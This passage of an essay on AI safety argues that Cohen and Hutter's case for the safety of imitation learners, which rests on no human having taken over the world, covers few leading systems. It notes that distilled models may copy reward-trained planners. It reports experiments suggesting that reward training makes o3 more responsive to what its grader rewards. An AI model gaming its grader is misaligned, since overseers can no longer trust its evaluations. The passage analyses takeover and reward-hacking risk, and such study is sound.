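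A conclusion about pure imitation covers few of the leading systems of 2026. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that every cutting-edge language model was a reinforcement learning agent with a KL penalty for moving away from a purely predictive model. Cohen and Hutter's argument for safety applies to the predictive model, and they consider reward-trained agents that plan over the long term much riskier. Reward training doesn't by itself establish the premise about goals, but Højmark and colleagues' experiments with o3 suggest that it can make a model more responsive to what its grader rewards.

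The case for safety also applies only to systems that copy humans, because it relies on the fact that no human has taken over the world. But Gato and DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models also copied reward-trained systems. Cohen and Hutter advise regulators to treat imitation learners more leniently than long-term planning agents. To apply that advice, a regulator would have to find out who or what produced the demonstrations, because a model that learns entirely by copying may be copying a reward-trained planner.
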